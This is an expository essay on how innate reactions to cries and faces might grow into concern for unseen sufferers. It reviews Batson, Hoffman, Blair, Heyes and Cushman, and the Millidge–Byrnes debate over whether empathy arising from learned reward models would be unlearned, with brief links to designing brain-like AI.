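# How innate responses to cries and faces come to support concern for people never seen

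## The question and the concepts it needs

From early in life, people react to simple signs that another creature is suffering, such as a cry, a scream, or a frightened or unhappy face. These signs are called distress cues. Many adults also care about people they will never see or hear, whose suffering they know of only as information. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about how reactions to distress cues could grow into this kind of concern, and about how often they do.

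Suppose a woman is reading a newspaper at home when a child begins to cry in the next room. She looks up at once and feels an urge to go to the door before she has any idea what is wrong. The child settles, and she goes back to the newspaper, where she reads that a famine abroad has left 200,000 people without enough food. This time she hears no cry and sees no face, but the report may still trouble her for the rest of the evening, and she may send money.

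Responses to cries are easier to explain than responses to faces. In *Ready for action*, Parsons, Young and colleagues (2013) recorded electrical activity in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps to control urgent behaviour, from four adults who had electrodes implanted there to treat chronic pain. Activity after infant sounds differed from activity after artificial sounds of matched loudness and rhythm within 49 milliseconds, and from activity after the distress calls of adults, cats and dogs at 86 milliseconds. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct*, which used magnetic recordings from outside the head, found that responses to infant and adult cries diverged within 100 to 200 milliseconds, even in adults who were not parents. This speed fits an innate detector, meaning a genetically specified circuit that responds to a simple sensory pattern before a person has learned what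 the pattern means. But neither result proves that the reaction is innate, since adults have had years to learn what babies sound like, and the midbrain study mixed cries with laughs and babbles.

No such detector can respond to the famine. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses the example of a spider to explain why in *Social drives 1* (2025). Genes can specify a circuit that reacts to a big spider in the field of view, but not one that reacts to the fact that a spider is nearby and out of view, because no particular pattern of light or sound goes with that fact. It exists only in the person's learned picture of the world, as does the famine. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. Each brain acquires its concepts during its own lifetime, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come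 to stand for them, and can't wire those neurons to a reaction.

The puzzle assumes that the cortex starts out with almost no concepts. Byrnes grants that one could reject this premise. Someone who did might suppose that humans are born with a rough concept of a person in pain. The reader would then have less to learn, but would still have to learn to connect the newspaper sentence to that concept.

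### Contagion, personal distress, concern and helping

The woman could be in different states when she hears the cry and when she reads the newspaper, and "empathy" covers several such states. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, acknowledges that the literature has no single definition and adopts a set of widely used ones. The definitions below are close to hers.

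Emotional contagion means coming to feel what another feels, with or without concern for them. A passenger who grows tense because everyone else in the cabin is tense has caught an emotion, perhaps without noticing where it came from. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, point out that contagion does not require knowing who the source is, because pain squeaks from an unidentified animal can be enough. An observer who chooses to approach the distressed individual rather than another has shown more than contagion, because the observer has identified who is distressed.

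Personal distress is an unpleasant state, caused by another's suffering, that motivates people to relieve their own discomfort, including by looking away. It need not resemble what the sufferer feels, as *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (2007) notes. For example, another person's grief may make an onlooker anxious.

Concern is a motivation to make another's suffering stop for that other's sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson divides it into an emotion and the motive that the emotion produces. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he describes the emotion as feeling *for* someone, as distinct from feeling *as* they feel. For example, a bystander can feel strong concern for an unconscious accident victim, even though the victim has no feelings to share.

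The primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to Batson, doubted that the two can be separated so cleanly. On his view, the other's situation becomes partly one's own, and empathy is almost always directed at both self and other. The accident victim example does not quite settle the disagreement, since de Waal could answer that the bystander imagines the pain the victim would have felt. If concern has to grow out of shared feeling, the newspaper reader must first feel something like hunger or grief before she can be concerned for the people in the famine. If Batson is right, she only needs to see them as in need and value their welfare.

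Helping is an act that benefits someone else, whatever the motive, so helping alone doesn't show that a person feels concern. Personal distress can also lead people to help. *Why help others* (2023), a review of research on rodents and young children, quotes Darwin's view that we relieve the sufferings of others to relieve our own painful feelings. We should be able to tell the motives apart by what people do when there is an easier way to feel better than helping.

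*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (2021) describes an experiment that Batson and his colleagues built on that idea. Women watched on a monitor as "Elaine", a fictional person, appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. The experimenters told some of the women that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own, expecting this to raise concern for her, and told others that she was very different. The women then learned that Elaine was especially sensitive to the shocks, and the experimenters asked each of them to take her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. Participants who thought Elaine was different from them helped less when they could leave, as people would if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. Being able to leave did not reduce helping among those who thought she was similar. According to In-Mind's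 *Altruism*, more than half a dozen experiments have used this logic, with consistent results.

Participants watched Elaine on a screen, however, and could stop seeing her by leaving the room. Someone who puts down a newspaper still has the famine in mind, so to escape suffering at a distance she has to forget it. Two later experiments varied how easily participants could put the victim out of mind. Even when forgetting was easy, participants whose concern the experimenters had aroused still helped more than the others.

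Batson mentions another test that does not depend on escape. Mark Sibicky and colleagues offered participants a way of helping that brought a short-term benefit to another person. For half the participants, the help also risked harming that person in the long term. In that half, participants who felt concern helped less. Someone who wants the good feeling of having helped has little reason to hold back.

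These experiments make it hard to explain concern as merely an attempt to relieve one's own distress. They do not rule out every self-interested motive, and some social psychologists think that apparent concern is really a sense of oneness with the victim. Batson accepts that we can never be sure we have considered all the alternative explanations.

### Four grades of unseen suffering

Unseen suffering is suffering that reaches a person only as a thought, a description or a number, with no distress cue present. It comes in grades:

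1. Suffering out of sight but known. A friend abroad is ill, and one knows it. No cue is present now, but memory holds the friend's face and voice.
2. Suffering that someone describes in words. The reader has never met the victim but learns about a particular individual and what happened.
3. Suffering known only as a number. "200,000 people" gives the reader nobody to picture.
4. Suffering in a creature so unlike a human that no innate detector would fire. A crab or a bee may be in full view and still offer nothing that such a circuit could pick up.

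Words alone can raise people's reported concern. Batson and colleagues gave undergraduate women a newspaper article about a volunteer who helped "Kayla" to recover from a badly broken leg. The articles differed only in who Kayla was. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 4.25 when she was a 20-year-old student, 5.42 when she was a three-year-old child, 5.22 for an adult dog and 4.84 for a puppy. The student was most like the readers but received the least concern. Batson takes this as support for the idea that concern for strangers is a generalised form of parental care. The result seems to conflict with the Elaine experiment, which had used similarity to raise concern, but both are compatible with Batson's view that concern only requires valuing the other's welfare. The ratings don't show how the words raised concern. A reader told about a hurt toddler may well picture one, in which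 case the description works by supplying an imagined cue.

The cue can be missing even when a creature is close by, if the creature is very unlike a human. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed about 3,500 people online pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species. Some chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one they would save from death. Both preferences were weaker for species whose ancestors had split from ours longer ago, levelling off at roughly 600 million years. The researchers attribute this to more distantly related species having fewer outward features that people can read as human-like.

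Choices about whom to save followed evolutionary distance less closely than judgements about feelings did. People chose to save the oak far more often than its relatives, and the tick far less often, so beliefs about a species evidently matter in addition to its looks. A survey of paired choices only ranks species against each other, so we can't tell from it whether anyone feels anything for the lowest-ranked ones.

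Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, suggests that innate detectors for faces, gaits and voices reliably lead people to care about their families and reliably fail to make them care about bacteria. Flies and bees fall in between, so a blog post or friends' opinions can sway a person either way. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, reports that people often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees or fish once they learn how these animals live. If so, learning can partly make up for the missing cue.

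### How learning attaches a reaction to something new

The theories about how this happens share a small vocabulary.

A world model is the learned set of concepts that a brain or an artificial agent uses to represent and predict its surroundings. It lets a person walk to the kitchen in the dark and expect to find milk in the fridge. For the newspaper reader, the famine exists only as a state of her world model.

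A reward function is the part of a learning agent that shapes what the agent wants by issuing positive or negative signals. Byrnes stresses that the signal is inside the brain and separate from whatever triggers it. For example, the same bowl of soup produces a large reward in a hungry person and very little in someone who has just eaten.

Conditioning is learning through pairing. After a few painful visits to the dentist, a patient tenses up at the whine of the drill, before anything touches a tooth. The sound was once neutral, but it now triggers a reaction that at first only the pain caused.

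Prediction error is the gap between what a learner expected and what happened, and it drives learning. Adam Marblestone, in an essay for Asterisk, notes that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely parallels such errors. Byrnes gives the example of a small child who meets an unfamiliar adult. He presents it as an exercise in how such circuits might work, not as an established account. The child expects nothing in particular, an innate circuit sets off fear, and the child learns from the mismatch to expect fear the next time this adult appears.

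Unlearning is the fading of a learned response when the expected outcome repeatedly fails to follow. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child's expectation of fear turns out wrong in the other direction and wears away. A simple version of the rule covers both cases. Let *V* be the strength of the expectation, *r* the outcome, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each experience,

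new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. If α is 0.2 and the expectation starts at 1, ten outcomes of 0 in a row reduce it to about 0.11.

Throughout her childhood, the woman heard the words "he's hurt" together with crying, and through conditioning, the thought of someone being hurt came to trigger part of her reaction to crying. When she reads about the famine in the newspaper, she has the thought, but no cry follows. If the cry is the outcome that counts, *r* is 0, and every such article should leave her a little less moved than the one before. Byrnes draws the same conclusion about the spider. Someone whose brain learned only this way would feel better as soon as she shut her eyes. People mostly don't, which suggests that something else is involved, and Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit that would supply it.

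### The two outcomes to decide between

Learning may extend the innate response to the idea of suffering itself. The response should then persist through long periods without cues such as cries or faces, and it should lead people to make sacrifices even when nobody is watching. Alternatively, the response may remain tied to those cues. It should then weaken as they become less frequent and return when one reappears, which would give charities a good reason to print a child's photograph on an appeal.

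A donation to famine relief does not prove that the donor feels concern for the recipients, because other motives could produce it. Batson counts loyalty to a group and commitment to moral principles as separate motives, and Byrnes gives a large role to the wish for other people's approval. An adult could send money every month on principle without any change in their innate reaction to cries.

A mixture is probably more likely than either pure case. The response might extend to a sick friend abroad but not to people known only through statistics. It might last only because real cries and faces renew it from time to time. Or personal distress might extend without concern, in which case someone reading about a stranger's suffering would stop reading to relieve their own distress.

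The same question faces anyone designing brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and chooses by algorithms similar to the human brain's. It arises because, as Byrnes notes, the programmers could write whatever reward function they liked, including one that reacts to human faces and voices. Most of the people such a machine affected would be represented only as concepts in its world model, so whether it cared about them would depend on how far that reaction spread beyond the faces and voices that trigger it.

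## Psychological theories of how the response to cries extends to absent people

The psychologists Martin Hoffman, James Blair and Cecilia Heyes have each proposed learning mechanisms that could help explain why a newspaper reader feels concern for people they have never seen. Hoffman and Blair both start from an early tendency to find other people's distress unpleasant, but they differ over what people later learn to associate with that feeling. Heyes doubts that infants start out sharing other people's feelings.

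### Hoffman's routes from a cry to a group

Hoffman (2000) defines empathy as feeling what is appropriate for another person's situation rather than one's own. If an onlooker sees a small boy laughing in the playground and knows that his father died that morning, her sadness counts as empathy even though the boy shows no distress. Because the definition refers to the person's situation rather than their expression, it allows for concern without a cue of distress, and Hoffman's theory has to explain how people come to feel such concern.

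Hoffman's theory begins with reactive crying, the tendency of newborns to cry when they hear another newborn cry. He treats this as a forerunner of empathy rather than empathy itself, because a newborn has little idea that the distress belongs to someone else. He then describes five processes that can arouse empathy.

The simplest mechanism is mimicry. An observer automatically copies another person's face, voice or posture, and feedback from the observer's own muscles produces some of the same feeling.

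The second mechanism is conditioning. A tense parent may hold a baby stiffly, which makes the baby uncomfortable while it sees the parent's worried face. Later, the worried face can upset the baby from across the room, and similar expressions on other people's faces can too.

Direct association draws on the observer's own past pain, so it can occur even if the observer and someone else were never distressed together. A girl who once cut her knee sees another child bleeding, and the sight brings back some of what she felt. Blood or a bicycle lying on its side in the road can be the cue, even without an expression of distress.

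These three processes need no language and very little thought, but each requires something to perceive. Direct association applies most widely, since it can work when the victim is silent or has already left, but a person reading about a distant famine has no face or other physical cue in front of her.

Language lets people respond to someone who is absent. In Hoffman's fourth process, mediated association, words connect another person's situation to the observer's experience. Suppose a friend writes that she has broken her wrist. The words may remind the reader of an injury of her own, or she may picture her friend wincing and react to the picture. Hoffman expects the response to be weaker than it would be face to face, because the reader has to decode the message first.

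The fifth process is role-taking, in which the observer deliberately imagines herself in the other person's place. She can imagine how she would feel there, or how the other person feels. Imagining her own reaction tends to produce the stronger feeling, but her own memories may then take over so that she stops thinking about the other person, which Hoffman calls egoistic drift. Role-taking can start from a fact alone, so it too can work with no cue present.

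In a summary reproduced in *Culture of Empathy Builder* (Center for Building a Culture of Empathy), Hoffman argues that empathy can be automatic or can depend on mental representations, and is both only in certain circumstances. He adds that empathy becomes less automatic with age but also increases. We would expect this pattern if empathy for absent people depends mainly on language and role-taking.

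None of the five processes guarantees concern. A child who has caught someone else's distress might only want it to stop. Hoffman argues that the feeling changes as children come to understand that other people are separate from them. Emotion Researcher's *Empathy and its Development* describes a period in which a toddler may offer a distressed adult the toddler's own toy. The toddler has noticed the distress but does not know what would relieve it. As the child's understanding of other people improves, part of the shared distress becomes sympathy, which in Hoffman's sense includes a wish to help the victim and is close to what Batson calls concern.

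Concern for groups develops in the same way. In later childhood, children learn that other people's lives continue when nobody is looking. A child who knows that a classmate is poor or chronically ill, even on days when she seems cheerful, can respond to her life as well as to her expression at the moment. A child who also has a concept such as "refugees" or "the poor" can apply the idea of a hard life to everyone it covers. In the terms of the previous section, Hoffman attributes most of this extension to the child's world model, which draws on feelings that the earlier processes supplied.

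This is the least secure step in the theory. Forming the concept of a group explains how someone can think about 200,000 hungry people, but not why the thought should come with any feeling, unless the person pictures one or two of them, in which case an imagined face has replaced the real one. Hoffman recognises that empathy favours people who are close and familiar, and argues that it needs support from moral principles such as justice. He suggests that these principles can become "hot cognitions", meaning beliefs that carry their own emotion. A girl who hears "nobody should go hungry" while she is upset about a hungry classmate might later feel something when she thinks of the principle alone. That would explain how a statistic could prompt feeling, although a person who acts on a principle may not be acting for the victims' sake.

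### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

Some animals stop attacking when their opponent shows signs of submission. In 1995, Blair proposed that humans have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006) restate the proposal in *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, saying that sad and fearful expressions raise the observer's arousal, draw attention and activate a threat response in the brainstem, which usually makes the observer freeze. This happens even when there is no violence.

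The learning that follows makes this a theory of morality. When a child hurts someone, the victim's distress acts as a punishment. Because the child is thinking of the act at that moment, conditioning makes the thought of it unpleasant, and eventually the thought alone is enough to cause discomfort.

Blair later replaced the single mechanism with a broader model of emotional learning, described in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (2007). In this model, the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, links the idea of an act with the victim's fear or sadness. It then passes on an expectation of punishment to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, which represents how good or bad the expected result would be. Other systems use that information to choose what to do. Because the amygdala also learns about non-moral matters, such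 as which objects cause pain, the model needs no mechanism specific to violence. The same kind of learning can also make an act attractive because it has made somebody happy.

Blair uses the theory to explain why children from the age of about 39 months treat hitting another child differently from breaking a convention, such as talking in class. They are more willing to allow talking if there is no rule against it, but they tend to think that hitting would be wrong even without a rule. Blair argues that removing the rule does not change the link between hitting and the victim's distress. He finds further support in people with psychopathy, who react less to others' distress and draw the distinction less clearly.

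### From a blow to a story about a blow

Suppose a four-year-old boy hits a playmate to get a toy truck. The playmate's face crumples and he starts to cry. According to Blair's theory, the unpleasant cry makes the boy stop, and because he is still thinking of hitting, that idea becomes somewhat unpleasant too.

The learning rule from the previous section gives rough numbers for this. Here *V* is how unpleasant the idea of hitting is, starting at 0, and the playmate's crying counts as an outcome of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, *V* is 0.2 after the first blow, 0.36 after the second and about 0.67 after the fifth. These numbers are only illustrative. The rule requires only that the idea of hitting and the crying occur together, so the boy does not need to understand anything about his playmate's mind.

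The next time he wants the truck, he thinks of hitting, and the thought is unpleasant before he raises his hand. He may ask for the truck or find another one.

That evening his sister tells him that a boy at her school hit a girl. He was not there, and his sister shows no distress as she tells the story. But her words bring to mind the same idea of hitting, which is now unpleasant, so he thinks that what the boy did was bad. He should still think so if she adds that the teacher had said hitting was allowed. His reaction to crying now extends to a harm he has only heard about.

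In a test that Blair and his colleagues cite, the psychologist Judith Smetana described acts with a nonsense word, so that people could not rely on already knowing the act. When told that "X has done dool and made Y cry", people treated dool as a moral offence. When told that dool had only led a teacher to tell X off, they treated it as a breach of convention.

Nobody has encountered "dool" before, so the idea of the act can't have become unpleasant through earlier pairings, and the reaction must come from "made Y cry". Blair and colleagues use the result to show that people treat an offence as moral when they believe it has a victim. Their later model allows for this result because people can respond to the expectation of a victim as well as to the presence of one. But this requires a larger extension than the explanation of hitting does, because the thought of someone crying must itself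 have become unpleasant, whatever caused the crying. That comes much closer to explaining the newspaper reader's concern, although "cry" still names a distress cue, unlike "crop failure".

### Heyes's challenge: the match itself is learned

Hoffman and Blair both assume that a child starts out disposed to react to other people's distress. Many researchers go further and hold that people inherit a mechanism for feeling what others feel. Preston and de Waal's *Empathy* (2002) is an influential account of this kind. Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), argues that people learn to feel what others feel.

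She separates two systems. Empathy1 is fast and automatic. A frown, a scream, the sight of a needle entering flesh, or a description vivid enough to make someone imagine such things triggers it, and it makes the observer's bodily state more like the other person's. Empathy2 is slower and more controlled. It can strengthen or dampen the automatic response depending on who the person is, whether the scene is real and what else the observer has to do. It also determines what the observer does, which may be to comfort the person or to make things worse.

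Heyes's argument is about where Empathy1 gets its matches. Why should the sight of someone else's frown produce the feeling that goes with one's own? Her answer is that each match is an association between an emotion as it feels from inside and the same emotion as it looks or sounds from outside, and that ordinary experience supplies the pairings in several ways:

- A crying baby hears the crying and feels distressed at the same time. Self-stimulation of this kind works for sounds, but not for facial expressions, because babies can't see their own faces.
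- Two people may react to the same event together. Fans at a football match see other fans wince at the moment when they are disappointed themselves.
- Caregivers copy babies' expressions, so a baby who feels sad often sees a sad face. In studies that Heyes cites, babies and caregivers matched each other's behaviour about once a minute when face to face, and in 79% of cases it was the caregiver who had copied the baby.

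On this view, newborns may learn even reactive crying from the sound of their own cries. Heyes also cites experiments in which rats froze when another rat was in pain only if they had received shocks themselves.

Her most direct evidence about adults comes from a 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues. Participants who experienced something unpleasant while seeing another person in distress showed stronger empathic responses. Others experienced something pleasant instead, and after only 16 such trials, measurements of their bodies and faces indicated indifference, or responses that the researchers described as "envious" and "sadistic". If evolution had fixed the match firmly, such a short procedure should not have reversed it. The experiment shows that experience can change the match in adults, but not whether they learned or inherited it, because experience can also modify an inherited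 response.

If Heyes is right, much would still be innate. Babies would feel distress and cry without having to learn how, and they would have the general ability to form associations, which they share with animals of every major group. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people, perhaps by affecting how much they are drawn to others, how well they identify emotions or how well they regulate their own. She also allows that people could inherit a tendency to learn matching associations more easily than mismatched ones, but says she has found no evidence of it.

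Heyes's argument weakens Blair's account less than Preston and de Waal's, because it concerns matching, which Blair's mechanism doesn't need. A child who freezes at a playmate's sad face need not feel sad. Blair's conditioning could start from an innate detector that triggers alarm or attention without copying the other person's feeling. But if babies also have to learn to find the sound of crying unpleasant, as Heyes suggests, then the playmate's cry is not a built-in punishment. The boy's reluctance to hit would then depend on two learned associations, one built on the other, and both would depend on how other people had treated him.

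### Aversion to the act or to its outcome

Blair's boy won't hit his playmate. Would he do anything for a child whom somebody else had hit?

Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, distinguish aversion to an act's outcome from aversion to the act itself. You may be averse to punching your mother in the face because it would hurt her. You may also find the thought of swinging your fist at her unpleasant even before you consider her pain. Miller and Cushman cite Hoffman among those whose theories depend on outcome aversion, and they use Blair's theory to explain how people could learn act aversion.

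*Simulating Murder* (2012), by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, tested whether act aversion exists. Some participants performed pretend acts of violence, such as firing a disabled handgun into an experimenter's face or smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Others watched these acts, and a third group performed harmless acts with similar movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife. The researchers told everyone that nobody would be hurt. They measured how much participants' blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. Before the acts, this measure rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to do something harmless.

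If people cared only about the outcome, performing and watching should have had the same effect, because the victim's fate was the same. But those who had watched said they felt as bad as those who had taken part, and both groups reported feeling worse than the people with the cardboard loaf. So watching pretend harm did upset people, though their blood vessels hardly reacted. Performers may also have worried about what the experimenters would think of them.

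Miller and Cushman report a later comparison that better addresses the worry about blame. Participants prepared to hurt someone either in a typical way, such as pulling the trigger of a gun, or in an odd way, such as pulling the trigger with a string. Their blood pressure rose more before the typical acts, although the imagined injury was the same and they would have been equally to blame in both cases. The typical movements more closely resembled acts that usually hurt people, and Blair's conditioning should respond to that difference.

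In another study, Miller and Cushman asked one group to rate how upsetting it would be to act out 23 methods of mercy killing in a film, where no one could be hurt. A second group rated how much suffering each method would really cause, and a third judged how wrong it would be to use it. The first two sets of ratings did not correlate significantly, but each strongly predicted the judgements of wrongness, and together they accounted for about 70% of the variation. People's moral judgements therefore seem to draw on both an aversion to the act itself and an aversion to the suffering it causes, and a theory that explained only one of them would be incomplete.

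In its 1995 form, Blair's theory explains outcome aversion only while the distress is in front of the child. The child is left with an aversion to acts, which isn't the same as concern for victims. This aversion would stop the child from hitting anyone and might lead to condemning those who do, but it gives no reason to help another child who has fallen over. It also wouldn't extend to harm that someone causes by unfamiliar means. As Cushman and colleagues point out, signing a torture order has terrible consequences, but the movement of a pen has no regular link with anyone's screams.

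Blair's later theory comes closer to describing concern. In it, the prefrontal cortex represents the victim's expected distress as a bad outcome, which is a form of outcome aversion. Blair and his colleagues suppose that someone who sees a parent punish a child for the child's own good weighs the child's present distress against the child's future well-being, and so judges the punishment by its results.

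Cushman (2013) describes two ways of choosing an action in learning theory. The first attaches a value directly to an action, based on how it turned out before. The second uses a causal model of the world to predict an action's outcome and then values that outcome. The boy's reluctance to hit could come entirely from values stored in the first way. A response to "dool", or to news of a distant famine, can't come from these values alone, because there is no familiar action for them to attach to. The person has to represent someone's suffering in a world model, and that representation has to be unpleasant in itself.

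Being upset by another person's injury is not necessarily concern for that person. To measure outcome aversion, Miller and Cushman asked people how upset they would be to see someone with a broken leg or a cut finger. A person could be very upset and only want to look away, which would be personal distress. The answers correlated well with a standard questionnaire measure of concern, so outcome aversion and concern often occur together. But nothing in Blair's mechanism turns the unpleasantness into a wish to help the victim for the victim's sake. Hoffman, by contrast, proposes that children's growing sense of other people as separate turns shared distress into sympathy.

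### Suffering that nobody caused and nobody can see

The theories differ most clearly in the case of a famine that follows a drought, where no one is to blame and the newspaper prints a number but no photograph.

Hoffman's theory applies even when no one is to blame for the suffering. In *Empathy, Its Arousal, and Prosocial Functioning*, a chapter of his 2000 book, Hoffman treats the innocent bystander, who comes across someone in pain or danger, as the basic moral situation. The cause of the distress may be an illness or the loss of a loved one. What people believe about the cause affects which emotion they feel. Someone who reads about a famine might be angry on the victims' behalf if soldiers had burned the crops, but should feel sympathy if the cause was a drought. Hoffman would therefore expect her to feel some concern about the drought, though less than if she could see a hungry child.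 Her concern should be stronger if she is old enough to think of a whole population as living in hardship, and if she takes the time to imagine what that is like.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a similar case against Blair, objecting that the violence inhibition mechanism would make people regard natural disasters as morally wrong, since disasters also cause distress. Blair and colleagues reply that people call harm wrong when someone intended it and bad when no one did. So the reader should think the famine is bad, and how strongly she feels this should depend on what she has learned to associate with famines. If she grew up with television pictures of crying children, the word "famine" may be enough to upset her, but "crop failure" might not. Her reaction should also show more readily in what she refuses to do than in what she gives. She might be horrified at the idea of stealing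 a hungry child's food and still not send money.

On Heyes's account, a report triggers the automatic response, Empathy1, if it makes the reader imagine something she has learned to match with a feeling of her own, whether or not anyone is to blame. People with different upbringings should therefore respond differently to the same article, and new experience should be able to change their responses. A number that calls up no image would not trigger Empathy1, so any shared feeling would have to come from Empathy2 alone. Heyes thinks this is possible in principle but probably rare.

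Pure act aversion predicts the least concern for absent people. If a person learned only an aversion to harmful acts from other people's cries, she could read about a drought and feel nothing, because she has not hurt anyone and is not imagining anyone else doing so.

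## Why a learned response to absent suffering should be unlearned

Hoffman, Blair and Heyes each explain how the thought of someone suffering could become unpleasant, but none explains why it would stay unpleasant for a newspaper reader who has it hundreds of times without ever hearing a cry. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that a brain which learns to predict its own rewards will come to care somewhat about other people without any special mechanism. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the same learning would soon remove this concern.

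### How empathy could arise by default

Millidge begins with a mismatch between the cortex's world model, which can be in an enormous number of states, and the reward function, whose output is far simpler, perhaps close to a single number. An animal that plans ahead has to judge how good or bad a situation would be before it gets there. So the brain learns a reward model, which predicts reward from the state of the world model. This model learns from situations the animal has been in and estimates the reward in new ones. A child who has burned her hand on one stove can use her reward model to judge a stove she has never touched.

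The world model can store what it knows about pain more efficiently by using one concept in both "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", and adding something to indicate whose pain it is. Millidge reckons that a brain with completely separate concepts for its own pain and other people's would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience. With a shared concept, the patterns of brain activity for the two thoughts will be similar.

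A predictor usually makes similar predictions for similar patterns. The child has learned from her own injuries that "I am in pain" is bad, so her reward model treats "she is in pain" as somewhat bad too. This effect, which Byrnes calls spillover, would happen even if her reward function reacted only to damage to her own body.

Millidge thinks spillover occurs in two separate predictors. The first predicts reward and guides plans, so spillover there makes the child want the other person's pain to stop. The second, based mainly in the amygdala, predicts bodily reactions such as flinching, so spillover there makes her wince. Understanding what another person feels is separate from both and comes from the world model. Someone who had that understanding without any spillover could use it to exploit people.

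Blair's theory starts from an unpleasant reaction to other people's cries, whereas Millidge's needs only a person's reaction to their own pain. But the same reasoning applies to the newspaper reader. If "a child is crying in front of me" and "a child is starving far away" both involve the idea of a suffering child, a response learned from the first should also occur with the second.

### What the theory predicts

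If empathy depends on similar representations, it should weaken gradually as others resemble us less. The survey of 52 species by Miralles and colleagues fits this. The chance that people would pick a species as the one whose feelings they understood better ranged from 0.91 to 0.12, with no sudden drop between vertebrates and other animals or between animals and plants. However, feeling that one understands an animal may depend only on the world model. Choices about which species to save are closer to motivation, and they correlated strongly (0.87) with the choices about understanding. But innate detectors for human-like faces and movements would produce much the same pattern, so we can't determine from the survey which explanation is right.

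Millidge also predicts that empathy should grow with a learner's capacity, because larger models form better general concepts and apply them more widely. He adds that larger models may make finer distinctions. This second effect works against the first, because a learner that distinguishes sharply between its own pain and other people's has less reason to respond to both.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, let researchers check whether a learned system represents its own states and other people's in similar ways. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found that one model used the same emotion representations for its own assistant character, for the user and for characters in stories. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a different pattern for pain. A direction in a model's internal activity responded strongly to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's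 suffering, although directions for fear and negative emotion did respond to the user. The test could not rule out that the pain direction represents the pain of whoever is speaking, rather than the model's own. Still, these results suggest that a learned system can use some representations for both itself and others and keep some separate, though they don't show that sharing a representation makes the system care.

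### Tofu and feta

Byrnes answers Millidge by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike, and people pick both up with a fork, so thoughts about them must overlap. But loving tofu doesn't make an adult like feta, because she knows that they are different foods and has a separate opinion of each.

He then compares a woman eating tofu with the same woman watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it. No sane adult confuses the two, though both involve tofu and eating. Only eating it herself gives her a pleasant taste and a full stomach, and only then should she chew.

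To predict well, a world model has to distinguish situations that have different consequences, and the reward model can then use that distinction. Suppose a girl's reward model predicts a pleasant taste when she sees Ahmed eating. No taste follows, so learning lowers the value she gives to his meal, and after enough of these errors she is indifferent to it. The same should happen with his pain, because she feels none when he stubs his toe.

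Byrnes accepts that spillover may occur for a short time. A child who likes tofu may be pleased to see feta until she tastes it or someone tells her what it is. A baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that the overlap in meaning is permanent, and thinks that evolution may have built social instincts on top of it. He denies only that the overlap by itself can motivate anyone for long.

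In the discussion below Byrnes's post, *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, Jan Kulveit proposed a different source of empathy. People are hard to predict, and each of us already has a brain that works like theirs, so using it to simulate them is efficient. Simulating someone's pain would then produce some of the same feeling. Another commenter doubted that the feelings would match, because when he wins a strategy game with a late surprise, he imagines his opponent's dismay and enjoys it.

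Byrnes replied that people can use a comparison without carrying over feelings that are irrelevant to it. Someone who enjoys the way a fork slides into tofu can reasonably expect to enjoy the same thing with feta, but that similarity gives her no reason to expect feta to taste good, even if she likes the taste of tofu. Likewise, someone with no evolved concern for others might think of her own pain when she sees Ahmed punched, realise that she isn't the one being hurt, and carry on with her day.

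*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that predictions of other people's emotions go to the same place in the brain as predictions of our own, and that we feel both unless something marks the emotion as someone else's. The essay adds that this helps people cooperate, so evolution would have kept it. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because a learner could discover which predictions concern other people. The benefit to cooperation may explain why evolution would favour such a mechanism, but not how the brain could avoid unlearning it. As Byrnes told another commenter, the brain can't do everything that evolution would favour. He compared this to asking a programmer to edit an image classifier's training code so that the classifier ends up confused about one car's tyres, which no edit could achieve.

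### Millidge's answer, and whether empathy fades

Byrnes had raised the objection a year earlier in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as his example. If someone's brain predicts a reward when another person eats chocolate, the reward won't arrive, and the brain should unlearn the prediction. But adults do have empathy, so Byrnes concluded that something must protect it. He suspected that the brain can detect when a thought is a simulation of someone else and then withholds the error signal.

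Millidge answered that the fading Byrnes described does happen, because people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience and get used to things they see often. He suggested that where empathy survives, the brain uses the spillover. Another region might check whether the person is a friend or an enemy, and then issue a real reward or punishment. This would allow for both shared happiness and pleasure at an enemy's misfortune.

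The second part concedes a good deal, because if a separate region issues the reward, then a special mechanism maintains empathy, and Millidge had set out to explain it without one. Byrnes asked how that region would distinguish friends from enemies, and later described Millidge's answer as a bit vague. Another commenter predicted that strong optimisation would remove the effect. Millidge agreed that it probably would, but said he saw the effect as a starting point that AI designers could strengthen. Some have since tried this by training artificial agents to represent themselves and others more similarly.

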